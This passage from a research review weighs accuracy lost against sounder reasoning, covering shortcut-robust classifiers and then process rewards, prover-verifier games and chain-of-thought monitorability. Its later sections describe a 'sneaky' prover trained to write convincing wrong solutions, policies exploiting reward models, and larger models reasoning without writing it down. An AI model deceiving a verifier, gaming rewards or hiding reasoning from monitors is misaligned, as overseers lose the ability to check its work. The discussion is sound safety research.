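| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 60.0% | 96.6% / 84.6% | 0.7 points | 24.6 points | 2.8% |
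| CelebA | 94.8% / 41.1% | 93.5% / 86.7% | 1.3 points | 45.6 points | 2.8% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% / 65.7% | 81.4% / 77.7% | 1.1 points | 12.0 points | 8.4% |

The averages already include the rare groups in their training proportions, so the break-even share counts only worst-group cases beyond those. If all errors are equally harmful, group DRO on CelebA does less harm once these extra cases exceed 2.8% of the total.

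These shares depend heavily on what the robust model is compared with. On CelebA, a strong penalty also changes standard training, raising average accuracy to 95.8% and lowering worst-group accuracy to 37.8%. Compared with that model, group DRO loses 2.3 points of average accuracy and gains 48.9 points on the worst group. On Waterbirds, group DRO has no loss because it beats the penalised standard model on both average accuracy (95.7% for the standard model) and worst-group accuracy (21.3%). Sagawa and colleagues also ran a larger comparison in which they tuned each method separately. In that comparison, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell 3.5 points, from 97.0% to 93.5%, and worst-group accuracy rose 27.7 points.

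| Data | Ordinary standard training as baseline | Same regularisation for both | Settings chosen separately for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2.8% | 0% (no loss) | 11.2% |
| CelebA | 2.8% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| MultiNLI | 8.4% | 10.7% | 11.0% |

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. In the larger comparison, the average accuracies on Waterbirds have standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points, so if the measured loss is 0.7 points, the true loss could be anywhere from near zero to 1.4. A loss of 1.4 points would put the break-even share at about 5%.

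The separate search gives a higher share on Waterbirds because it picked the settings with the best worst-group accuracy, regardless of average accuracy. Gaining the last few points of worst-group accuracy lowers the average considerably. One setting adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the group's size, so that small groups count for more. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. This step alone breaks even only if extra waterbirds on land make up 33% of cases. A developer who wants to minimise total harm would therefore often not choose the most robust model available.

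### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO retrains the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether that was necessary. A network with standard training on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the usual test images and 93.7% on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained with no birds on the wrong background scored 38.4% on the usual images and 94% on the grey ones. Training on grey backgrounds from the start gave 95.5%, so both networks had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as they could have, but gave the background too much weight in the final decision.

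The remedy is to refit only the network's last layer, using a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group. This takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even for large image models. It works only if the network has already learned the right feature. One test placed a simple digit above a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit always matched the correct answer in training. The network learned too little about the vehicles for the method to work.

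Kirichenko and colleagues matched or beat the best earlier worst-group scores. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the method and reported accuracy for every group, showing which groups lost accuracy. Their second dataset was the skin photographs with coloured patches. No cancerous image in that collection has a patch, so they pasted patches onto some of the cancerous images for the test.

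| Group | Standard training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Cancerous, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Cancerous, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The effect of retraining on accuracy depends on the mix of cases in the test. On the bird test set, where half the backgrounds are misleading, overall accuracy rose from 91.2% to 93.5%. If the groups were weighted as in the training data, where 5% of backgrounds are misleading, it would have fallen from about 98.1% to 95.3%.

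The table also shows that a break-even share based on the worst group can be too low. If we count only extra waterbirds on land, retraining breaks even at about 13%. But landbirds on water are also unusual cases, and they are more than three times as numerous in the training data and gain only 4.8 points. When we average over both kinds of bird in their training proportions, retraining loses 3.4 points when the background fits and gains 8.3 when it misleads, so the break-even share of misleading backgrounds is 29%. The 2019 shares may be too low for the same reason. A developer who expects all kinds of unusual case should average the gain over all of them.

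For the skin images, accuracy is a poor measure because the retrained classifier found many more cancers but also raised many more false alarms. Among 1,000 lesions without patches, in the training proportions, it would find about 42 more cancers and wrongly flag about 133 more harmless lesions. That is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, and most patients would probably agree that it is. Some of this change may have nothing to do with patches. Half of the images used for retraining were cancerous, compared with 12% in the original training data, and that alone would make a classifier more likely to diagnose cancer. A developer could get some of the same effect by lowering the threshold for a positive result.

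Retraining also did not fully remove the shortcut. Le and colleagues mapped which parts of each image influenced the result and found that the retrained model still reacted to the patch in some images. Some units in the network responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present. Refitting the last layer can change how much weight such a unit gets, but it cannot separate the unit's response to the lesion from its response to the patch.

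### Text classifiers and the falling price

Early corrections for text models often lowered in-distribution accuracy. These methods trained a deliberately weak model on only the shortcut, used it to find the examples the shortcut could solve, and gave those examples less weight. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, argued that this discards useful training data, since the main model may still learn something else from those examples.

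Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example and changes how certain the model should be about it. An ordinary model, the teacher, first gives each possible answer $j$ a probability $p_j$. The weak model then supplies $\beta$, the probability it gives to the correct answer using the shortcut alone. The final model trains on softened targets:

$$p'_j = \frac{p_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,1-\beta}}.$$

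When $\beta$ is 0, the target is the teacher's own prediction, and as $\beta$ approaches 1, the target probabilities for all answers become equal. If the teacher gives three answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and $\beta$ is 0.8, the targets become about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. The model still learns which answer is right, but training does little to make it confident on the basis of the shortcut.

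Utama and colleagues tested this on MultiNLI with BERT, a language model from 2018. The shortcut was word overlap. When two sentences share most of their words, the second usually follows from the first. HANS, a separate test set, contains pairs for which this fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, while accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI stayed at 84.3%. Because there was no measured loss in ordinary accuracy, the break-even share is zero.

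Results for a second shortcut were more mixed. Crowd workers who wrote the second sentences left clues in their wording, so a model can often guess the answer without reading the first sentence. On a harder test without such easy guesses, one older method gained 2.4 points but lost 3.8 on ordinary questions, for a break-even share of 61%. Another gained 3.0 points and lost 0.8, for a break-even share of 21%. Confidence regularisation lost nothing on ordinary questions but gained only 1.5 points on the harder test. A developer who expected mostly hard questions would have done better with the second older method.

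*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) introduced a newer method and compared it with these on the same data. The method first trains a small model and treats the examples that model gets wrong as the minority, where the shortcut probably fails. Whenever the main model then trains on a majority example, the method mixes in the internal representation of a random minority example with the same answer. The minority example contributes between 0 and 50% of the mixture. The label stays correct, but the shortcut becomes a weaker clue to it. The method doesn't need group labels in the training data.

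The next table gives break-even shares calculated from their results, again with equal costs. The task in FEVER is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, and in QQP it is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. For these two and MultiNLI, the unusual cases come from separate tests built so that the shortcut fails. CivilComments and FDCL18 contain online comments labelled for toxicity or abuse, and their unusual cases are extra examples from minority groups.

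| Method | MultiNLI | FEVER | QQP | CivilComments | FDCL18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 5.6% | 9.9% | 3.5% | 34% | 19% |
| Last-layer retraining | 4.8% | 15% | 3.9% | 19% | 19% |
| Confidence regularisation | 2.1% | 17% | 2.1% | 21% | 20% |
| Interpolated learning | 2.2% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.6% | 8.9% |

On CivilComments, group DRO lowered average accuracy from 85.2% to 82.1% and raised minority accuracy from 63.5% to 69.5%. Interpolated learning reached 84.7% average and 73.9% minority accuracy, so most of group DRO's 3.1-point loss came from the method rather than from ignoring the shortcut. Differences within a column reflect differences between methods, and the lowest figure is only an upper limit on the accuracy a model must lose to have sound reasons on that task, since someone may find a better method next year. A regulator who had set an acceptable loss from the group DRO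 results would now be letting developers lose far more accuracy than necessary.

The smallest losses in this comparison are too small to trust. Interpolated learning lost 0.3 points on MultiNLI, where the standard deviation between training runs was 0.3 to 0.5. Korakakis and colleagues were also testing their own method against rivals, which tends to favour the new method. Confidence regularisation lost 0.2 points on MultiNLI and 1.3 on FEVER in this comparison, although it had lost no accuracy on MultiNLI when its inventors tested it.

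Corrections that sacrifice little accuracy can also leave much of the problem in place. On the QQP test built to defeat the shortcut, interpolated learning raised accuracy from 33.8% to 56.9%, which is still poor for a yes-or-no question. Larger models helped less than one might expect. T5-3B, with three billion parameters, scored 51.2% on that test after standard training and 65.1% with interpolation. T5-3B is tiny by 2026 standards, so these figures are weak evidence of how much accuracy current language models would lose.

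### Rare cases and missing labels

Most of these experiments give the developer help that would be missing in practice. Someone has already identified the shortcut and labelled the groups, and the data used to choose settings contain plenty of rare cases. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on the wrong background in the validation set, compared with only 5% of images in the training set. They say tuning on a skewed set would probably be harder and noisier. Kirichenko and colleagues note that even methods designed to train without group labels usually rely on validation data with many minority cases.

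Rough labels can be enough for training. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups. It reached 86.7% with the gender label, while standard training with the same penalty reached 37.8%.

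A shortage of rare cases does more damage. Most of Delzer and Bender's datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the shortcut held for 98% of the images in at least one class, leaving 8 training images and 2 validation images in each minority group. A group's accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing settings by it is close to guesswork.

Under these conditions, last-layer retraining achieved little. On face images where a watermark's opacity correlated with whether the person was smiling, in the version with a single minority group, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.0% to 1.5%, while Group DRO reached 42.7%. The comparison put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage, because Delzer and Bender refitted the layer on 32 images from the original training set instead of held-out ones. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so there was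 little to correct. But on microscope images of ovarian follicles, with 372 images for refitting, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method on that dataset.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest average accuracy across groups on six of nine datasets. An image generator alters each picture until the model changes its answer, and an expert then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the altered picture goes into the training set with its original label. Worst-group accuracy on the smiling faces was 84.4%. But the expert in these experiments was a second model trained on unbiased data, which a real developer would not have. A human expert would have to judge about 4,000 pictures, four altered versions of each of 1,000 images. On one version of the tissue images, the method lowered worst-group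 accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

Delzer and Bender also tried to find the group labels automatically, by clustering maps of the image regions that drove each prediction. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and only after much manual work. In one dataset the clusters followed background colour instead of gender. The study reports accuracy by group but not how much each correction reduced ordinary accuracy, so its results serve more as a caution about methods than as evidence of how much accuracy is lost.

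Two recent methods try to do without group labels. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, first train a teacher network on a small set of medical images without the shortcut. A second network then trains on the full, biased collection while matching the teacher's predictions at several depths. In many cases it performed about as well as a network trained on clean data, but the method still requires a small clean set. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, require no clean examples. Their method compresses each image into a list of features and adds random noise to them during training, with the most noise on the features that correlate most strongly with the answer. They report no loss of performance on data without a shortcut. The method relies on shortcuts predicting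 the answer better than sound features do, as they do in most benchmarks by design. If a sound feature predicts the answer better, the method adds most of the noise to that feature instead.

### When one shortcut replaces another

Most of these experiments contain one shortcut, while real data usually contain several. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, removing the known shortcuts can push a model towards unidentified ones, and the usual tests would miss this because they cover only the known ones. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a method for handling several shortcuts at once but leaves open the effect of their interactions.

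Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, used a simplified model to work out when the problem arises. Alavi studied edits that change a shortcut but not the right answer, such as replacing a background or removing a watermark. Training on edited images teaches the model to ignore that shortcut, which is then "covered". A feature that points to the right answer with probability $\rho$ in training gets a weight of $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. When the sound feature is correct, the model gets a case right if the combined weight of that feature and the uncovered shortcuts that point the right way is greater than the combined weight of the uncovered shortcuts that point the wrong way.

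Suppose the sound feature is reliable 85% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 90%, which gives them weights of 1.73, 2.94 and 2.20. When only the watermark is misleading, the total is $1.73 + 2.94 - 2.20$, or about 2.5, and the model is right. If a developer covers the background, which had been offsetting the watermark, the total falls to $1.73 - 2.20$, or about −0.5, and the model is wrong. Covering both shortcuts leaves 1.73, so the model is right regardless of the background and watermark. Alavi proves that in this setting covering another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower the accuracy of particular groups.

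The weights also show why benchmark results may not carry over to weaker shortcuts. A shortcut that holds 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, while one that holds 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. A model relies much less on the weaker shortcut, so removing it brings a smaller gain.

Alavi tested the theory on images of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with a watermark as a second shortcut. A model with standard training scored 98.9% on ordinary images and 66.5% on the worst group. Covering the background raised the worst group to 93.4% but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. With both covered, the worst group reached 98.2%. The losses were much larger in a test on photographs of cats and dogs with eight shortcuts,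 where covering four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading. A supplier's report that it has removed one named shortcut is therefore weak evidence of safety for a buyer or regulator, and the removal may have caused new errors for some users.

An automatic checker is meant to reject edits that change the right answer, but it sometimes accepts them. When the edits covered only the background, a 5% rate of such mistakes lowered worst-group accuracy on the birds from 93.4% to 63.4%, below that of standard training. Covering both shortcuts made the model less sensitive to these mistakes. In Alavi's tests, a person could catch the worst type of edit by inspecting a small sample of each type, since all 50 sampled edits of the worst type were bad.

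The best results came from exact edits, which were possible only because the researchers had assembled the images themselves. Worst-group accuracy on the standard Waterbirds test was 80.0% when an image generator made the edits, compared with 93.5% for exact edits, 92.2% for last-layer retraining and 74.1% for standard training. Many of the generated edits that passed the check had failed to change the background. On CelebA, where the shortcut is gender, generated edits did not help.

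Alavi's two main image experiments also show most clearly how much accuracy is lost by relying on sound reasons when the method works as intended. With both shortcuts covered, the bird classifier scored at least 98.2% on every group, so on any mix of images it lost at most 0.7 points compared with standard training, and its break-even share is at most 2.2%. In the other experiment, a network learned to tell cats from dogs from 8,000 training images with four planted shortcuts. Standard training scored 99.2% on ordinary images and 0.0% on the worst group, and full coverage raised the worst group to 70.9%. But a model could reach only about 73% accuracy using the animals alone, so one that ignored all four shortcuts would lose about 26 points on ordinary images, which gives a break-even share of about 27%.

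Both experiments refitted only the network's last layer on edited images, but the networks had learned different things beforehand. The bird network had been pretrained on a large general image collection and could already recognise birds well, so refitting brought its worst-group accuracy to 95.7%. The cat-and-dog network was trained from scratch, and its worst-group accuracy reached 19.0%. A developer facing a loss of 26 points should look for more images or a pretrained network before a better correction method.

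## Controlled experiments on language models

Most of the experiments on language models use mathematics. Training for better or clearer reasoning has raised accuracy, left it unchanged or lowered it by about 20 points, depending on what the developer rewarded. These results vary more than one would expect in mathematics, where a problem normally contains everything needed to solve it and sound reasoning leads to the right answer. Losses should therefore be less common than in image classification, where a model that ignores a shortcut can lose information it has no other way of getting.

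### Rewarding steps or final answers

A developer can reward a model for a correct final answer or for correct steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. One version learned from whichever of its own attempts reached the right answer, and another learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. The first got 23.5% of the test problems wrong and the second 22.3%, so learning from steps did not reduce accuracy.

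The reasoning differed more. Human raters checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from each version and found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the first version's and 11.4% of the second's. Out of every 100 problems attempted, the first version therefore gave about 15 correct answers with faulty reasoning, and the second about 9. These rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. The first version's rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a wrong step, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

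The best system in the study got 12.7% of the problems wrong, and 3.4% of its correct solutions contained a faulty step, compared with previous bests of 16.8% and 14.0%. It was trained first on the human-written solutions and then with a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. The reward model was trained only on whether final answers were correct, yet its scores agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the correctness of the final answers. In this study, sounder reasoning required extra human work to write the solutions, but it did not reduce accuracy.

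A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reported a case in which feedback on steps raised accuracy. People labelled 800,000 steps in solutions to competition problems as right, wrong or unclear. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. One doubtful step could therefore give a solution a low score, as could many slightly doubtful ones, since ten steps at 95% each give only 60%. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, picking the highest-scoring of 100 solutions gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% when the scores came from a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models had different training data, but step feedback also gave higher accuracy in a smaller experiment with identical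 data.

An alignment tax is the performance that a developer gives up by using a safer method. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* described its result as a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics. That description is a little generous, because Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. They showed that checking steps is a good way to find right answers, but not that a model trained on its steps will reason better without giving up performance.

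### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Both of those studies used models that are now several generations old, but the problem they measured persists. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,000 samples from a mathematics model with seven billion parameters and found flawed reasoning, as judged by Claude, in 26% of the samples with correct answers. In one puzzle about finding a counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, a model began by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest. The pans would be unequal even if every coin were genuine, so the weighing gave it no useful information, but it still reached the correct answer of two weighings.

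A short formula explains why rewarding final answers does not remove such solutions. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model reasons soundly. Suppose that sound reasoning always gives the right answer and that flawed reasoning gives it with a small probability $\epsilon$. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

$$E[r] = \alpha + \epsilon(1-\alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the model is right 68% of the time, and 8 of those 68 points come from flawed reasoning. Training reinforces correct answers from flawed reasoning as strongly as those from sound reasoning.

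Ye and colleagues found that adding step scores to the reward was unstable. A reward model trained beforehand can misjudge the unfamiliar solutions that appear during training, and the language model then learns to produce whatever it scores highly. They used the step scores as a filter instead. They had the model generate more attempts than needed, dropped the correct ones with the weakest steps, and rewarded the rest for their final answers as usual. This improved both accuracy and reasoning compared with ordinary training, and the gain in accuracy was still almost 2% larger when both methods used the same amount of computing.

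The filter is not very precise. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would have removed 50%. About 18% of the solutions that passed would still have been flawed. The filter helped anyway, which suggests that training on flawed solutions does real damage, even when their answers are correct.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined where these successes come from. They use "miracle step" for the point where a solution that has gone wrong or got stuck suddenly states the correct result. They had a small model answer the same problems without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for other kinds of flawed success. The model had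 probably seen some of these answers before and remembered them.

Models that rely on remembered answers fail on new problems. To discourage this, Mang and colleagues wrote a rubric for each problem and had a reward model grade the whole solution against it. They then gave the trained models 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. The model trained with final-answer rewards found at least one correct solution with sound reasoning for 26.7% of the problems, compared with 62.6% for the model trained with rubric rewards. When any correct answer counts, regardless of the reasoning, the figures are about 58% and 84%. Rubric rewards also made miracle steps, in which a solution jumps to the correct answer without a valid derivation, 71% less common.

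In this experiment, right-reasons training clearly raised accuracy. The result could differ on a test full of familiar problems, where a model that no longer relies on memory would lose marks it had gained through recall. A developer should therefore measure any accuracy loss on problems written after the model's training data were collected, as Lightman and colleagues did with their exams.

Larger models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. On 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, three leading models from 2025 also reached some correct answers through flawed reasoning: 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The questions were chosen for this difficulty, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

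### Step rewards that make reasoning worse

Rewarding steps does not guarantee better steps. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on GSM8K with different mixtures of the two rewards. A step earned a reward if its result matched a calculation in the reference solution. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and checked whether the reasoning was valid on 45 of them.

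| Reward | Correct answers | Solutions with valid reasoning, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 53.8% | 18 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 10 |
| 90% steps, 10% final answers | 61.1% | 27 |

Rewarding only steps gave the best accuracy but the worst reasoning. Palandye and colleagues say that step rewards improved both, but their own figures suggest the opposite for reasoning. With 45 solutions, the difference between 10 and 18 could be chance, though the difference between 10 and 27 is much harder to explain that way.

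The likely reason is that the reward checked numbers and not logic. A solution could earn rewards for matching calculations even if it digressed or contradicted itself, and the steps-only model's solutions averaged 6.5 steps longer than the reference. Giving even a tenth of the weight to the final answer made solutions shorter and more coherent but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Accuracy did not vary smoothly with the weighting, however. With a tenth of the weight on steps and the rest on final answers, it was 49.3%, lower than with no step reward.

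*Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* dropped partial credit for steps because it reduced accuracy. One possible reason is that a wrong solution can contain many good steps, and rewarding those steps can teach the model to write fluent wrong solutions. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes subtracting the average step score of all wrong attempts at a problem from the score of each wrong attempt. Three wrong attempts with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would get bonuses of 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The model still learns which wrong attempt came closest, but the bonuses sum to zero, so wrong attempts gain nothing as a group.

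A supplier's claim that it trained a model on reasoning steps is therefore poor evidence that the model reasons well. A buyer or regulator needs to know what the training rewarded, and would do better to ask for an independent check of the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers.

### The prover-verifier game and the legibility tax

Developers sometimes want solutions that other people can check, but rewarding only correct answers can make solutions harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

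Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which judges them. The game runs in rounds:

1. The verifier studies a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover receives problems along with a role, helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for solutions that are incorrect but convincing.
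3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data. Both models start again from their original state, and the next round begins.

The sneaky role helps train the verifier, which would otherwise learn to accept any solution that looks tidy. The verifier should accept the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject incorrect solutions from any prover of the same kind (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues could only approximate both. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller than that range made training unstable, and one as large as the prover left the solutions hard to read.

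The details of the reward suggest where accuracy gets lost. For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and $V'$ is how far the verifier's score for a solution lies above or below the batch average. In the helpful role, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if the solution is correct and } V' > 0,\\ -V' & \text{if the solution is incorrect and } V' > 0,\\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

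A correct solution that the verifier rates slightly less convincing than average receives a reward of −1, which is worse than the −0.5 for an incorrect solution that scores 0.5 above average. This discourages the prover from using a correct method that the verifier cannot follow. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse with it.

By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the original model's. The helpful prover was much more accurate than the original model, but still well below the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness, and calls this 20-point gap the legibility tax.

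Whether a 20-point loss in accuracy is too much depends on how many errors readers catch. Out of 100 problems, the plain model gets 20 wrong and the legible model gets 40 wrong. If readers miss half of the plain model's errors, 10 go undetected. The legible model leaves fewer undetected errors only if readers miss less than a quarter of its errors. Even then, it gives 20 fewer right answers, and someone has to find those another way. This tradeoff is not worth making for school mathematics. It could be worth making where an undetected error would do great damage and a person can take over the rejected cases.

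Kirchner and colleagues thought their measurement might be too pessimistic. Their prover had to use the same text both to work out the answer and to explain it, and a model might do better if it could first reason in any form and then write a clean solution. They also used a single, fairly easy dataset.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tested that idea. They trained one model, the solver, only to get answers right. A second model, the translator, then rewrote each solution so that a small verifier could check it, and training penalised the translator whenever it changed the solver's answer. It kept the answer 99.8% of the time on new problems. Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was as follows:

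| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model that both solves and explains | 22.3% |

The legibility tax had almost disappeared. The last row probably overstates the benefit of the separation, because the combined model had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. They also used a model from 2023, which is weak by current standards, and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They only observed that the texts generally became shorter and better organised.

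A larger difficulty is that the translator doesn't affect how the solver reaches its answers. If an answer comes from memorization or pattern matching, the translator has to construct an argument for it afterwards. That can be acceptable in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how anyone found it. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check a solution, from an account of how the model reasoned.

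In medicine, by contrast, there is often no proof to check. In the pneumonia case, a translator could receive the prediction that an asthmatic patient is at low risk and write a sensible-looking justification based on age and blood pressure. The dangerous asthma rule would still be in use and would be harder to notice. Separating the two jobs therefore makes answers checkable with little loss of accuracy, but it does not ensure that the model reaches them for the right reasons.

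It also means that the translator writes justifications for the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of its answers in this experiment. During training, the reward discourages convincing translations of wrong answers. Once the system is in use, nobody knows which answers are wrong, so safety depends on the verifier or the human reader. The system also has to write every solution twice, which replaces some of the accuracy loss with extra computing.

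### Paying for monitorability with computing

A monitor is a person or a second model that watches for misbehaviour, often by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict relevant facts about a system's behaviour, such as whether it used a hint or cheated on a coding task. OpenAI built 13 evaluations to measure this. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor.

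OpenAI also trained a series of models of different sizes, the largest with about a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. A large model that reasoned briefly and a smaller one that reasoned at length could reach similar scores, but the smaller one was easier to monitor, plausibly because a larger model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

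Choosing the smaller model takes more compute to reach the same score. A developer could instead use that extra compute to let the large model reason for longer, which would give a slightly better score but less monitorability. The monitorability tax is the extra compute in the first comparison and the lost capability in the second.

Extra computing is easier to price than extra errors. Suppose the smaller model costs a quarter as much per token but writes six times as many tokens, so each task costs 1.5 times as much. If better monitoring prevents one more incident in every 100,000 tasks, and each incident does $10,000 of harm, the monitoring is worth up to 10 cents more per task. A deployer that bears only a tenth of the harm would pay up to one cent.

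OpenAI's result is a first measurement and not yet a stable estimate. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, and the comparison ignored the extra time users wait for longer reasoning. Some of the benefit may also be available with less compute. Monitoring improved when OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about what they had done and let the monitor read the reasoning behind the replies. A deployer could do this only for suspicious cases and use no extra compute on the rest.

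### Restoring monitorability after training

Developers also have a commercial reason to make reasoning shorter, since every token costs money. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, October 2026) measured how this affects monitoring and whether further training can repair any harm. The researchers rewarded GPT-OSS-120B, a model with downloadable weights, for correct answers with short chains of thought. A language model then graded the chains on two scales from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output.

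Legibility and coverage are each scored from 0 to 4, and the monitorability score is the square root of their product. A chain with 4 for legibility and 1 for coverage gets 2, below its average of 2.5, because a clear text that omits the important part is not much use. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, compression lowered the mean score from 3.79 to 3.48.

The repair rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it. For each question, the model writes $n$ chains, each followed by an output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after chain $k$, and let $T_i$ be the length of output $i$ in tokens. The reward for chain $i$ is

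$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar p_i}, \qquad \bar p_i = \frac{p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in}}{n}.$$

Suppose there are four chains and the output is a single token. If the output has a probability of 80% after its own chain and 20% after each of the others, the average is 35% and the reward is $\log(0.80/0.35)$, or about 0.83. If the probability is 80% after every chain, the reward is zero, because knowing which chain the model wrote would not help predict the output.

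Training concentrates on the least informative chains. A second term limits how far the outputs that follow a given chain can drift from the original model's. The training requires no labels for good or bad behaviour and no monitor.

On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the token savings. For example, if compression had shortened a chain from 1,000 tokens to 400, the repaired chain would have about 520. The method recovered 42.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of 14 subjects, and 23.6% on competition mathematics (AIME), although training used only science questions.

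The effect on accuracy was small or favourable:

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Original, with monitorability training | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Compressed | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Compressed, with monitorability training | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

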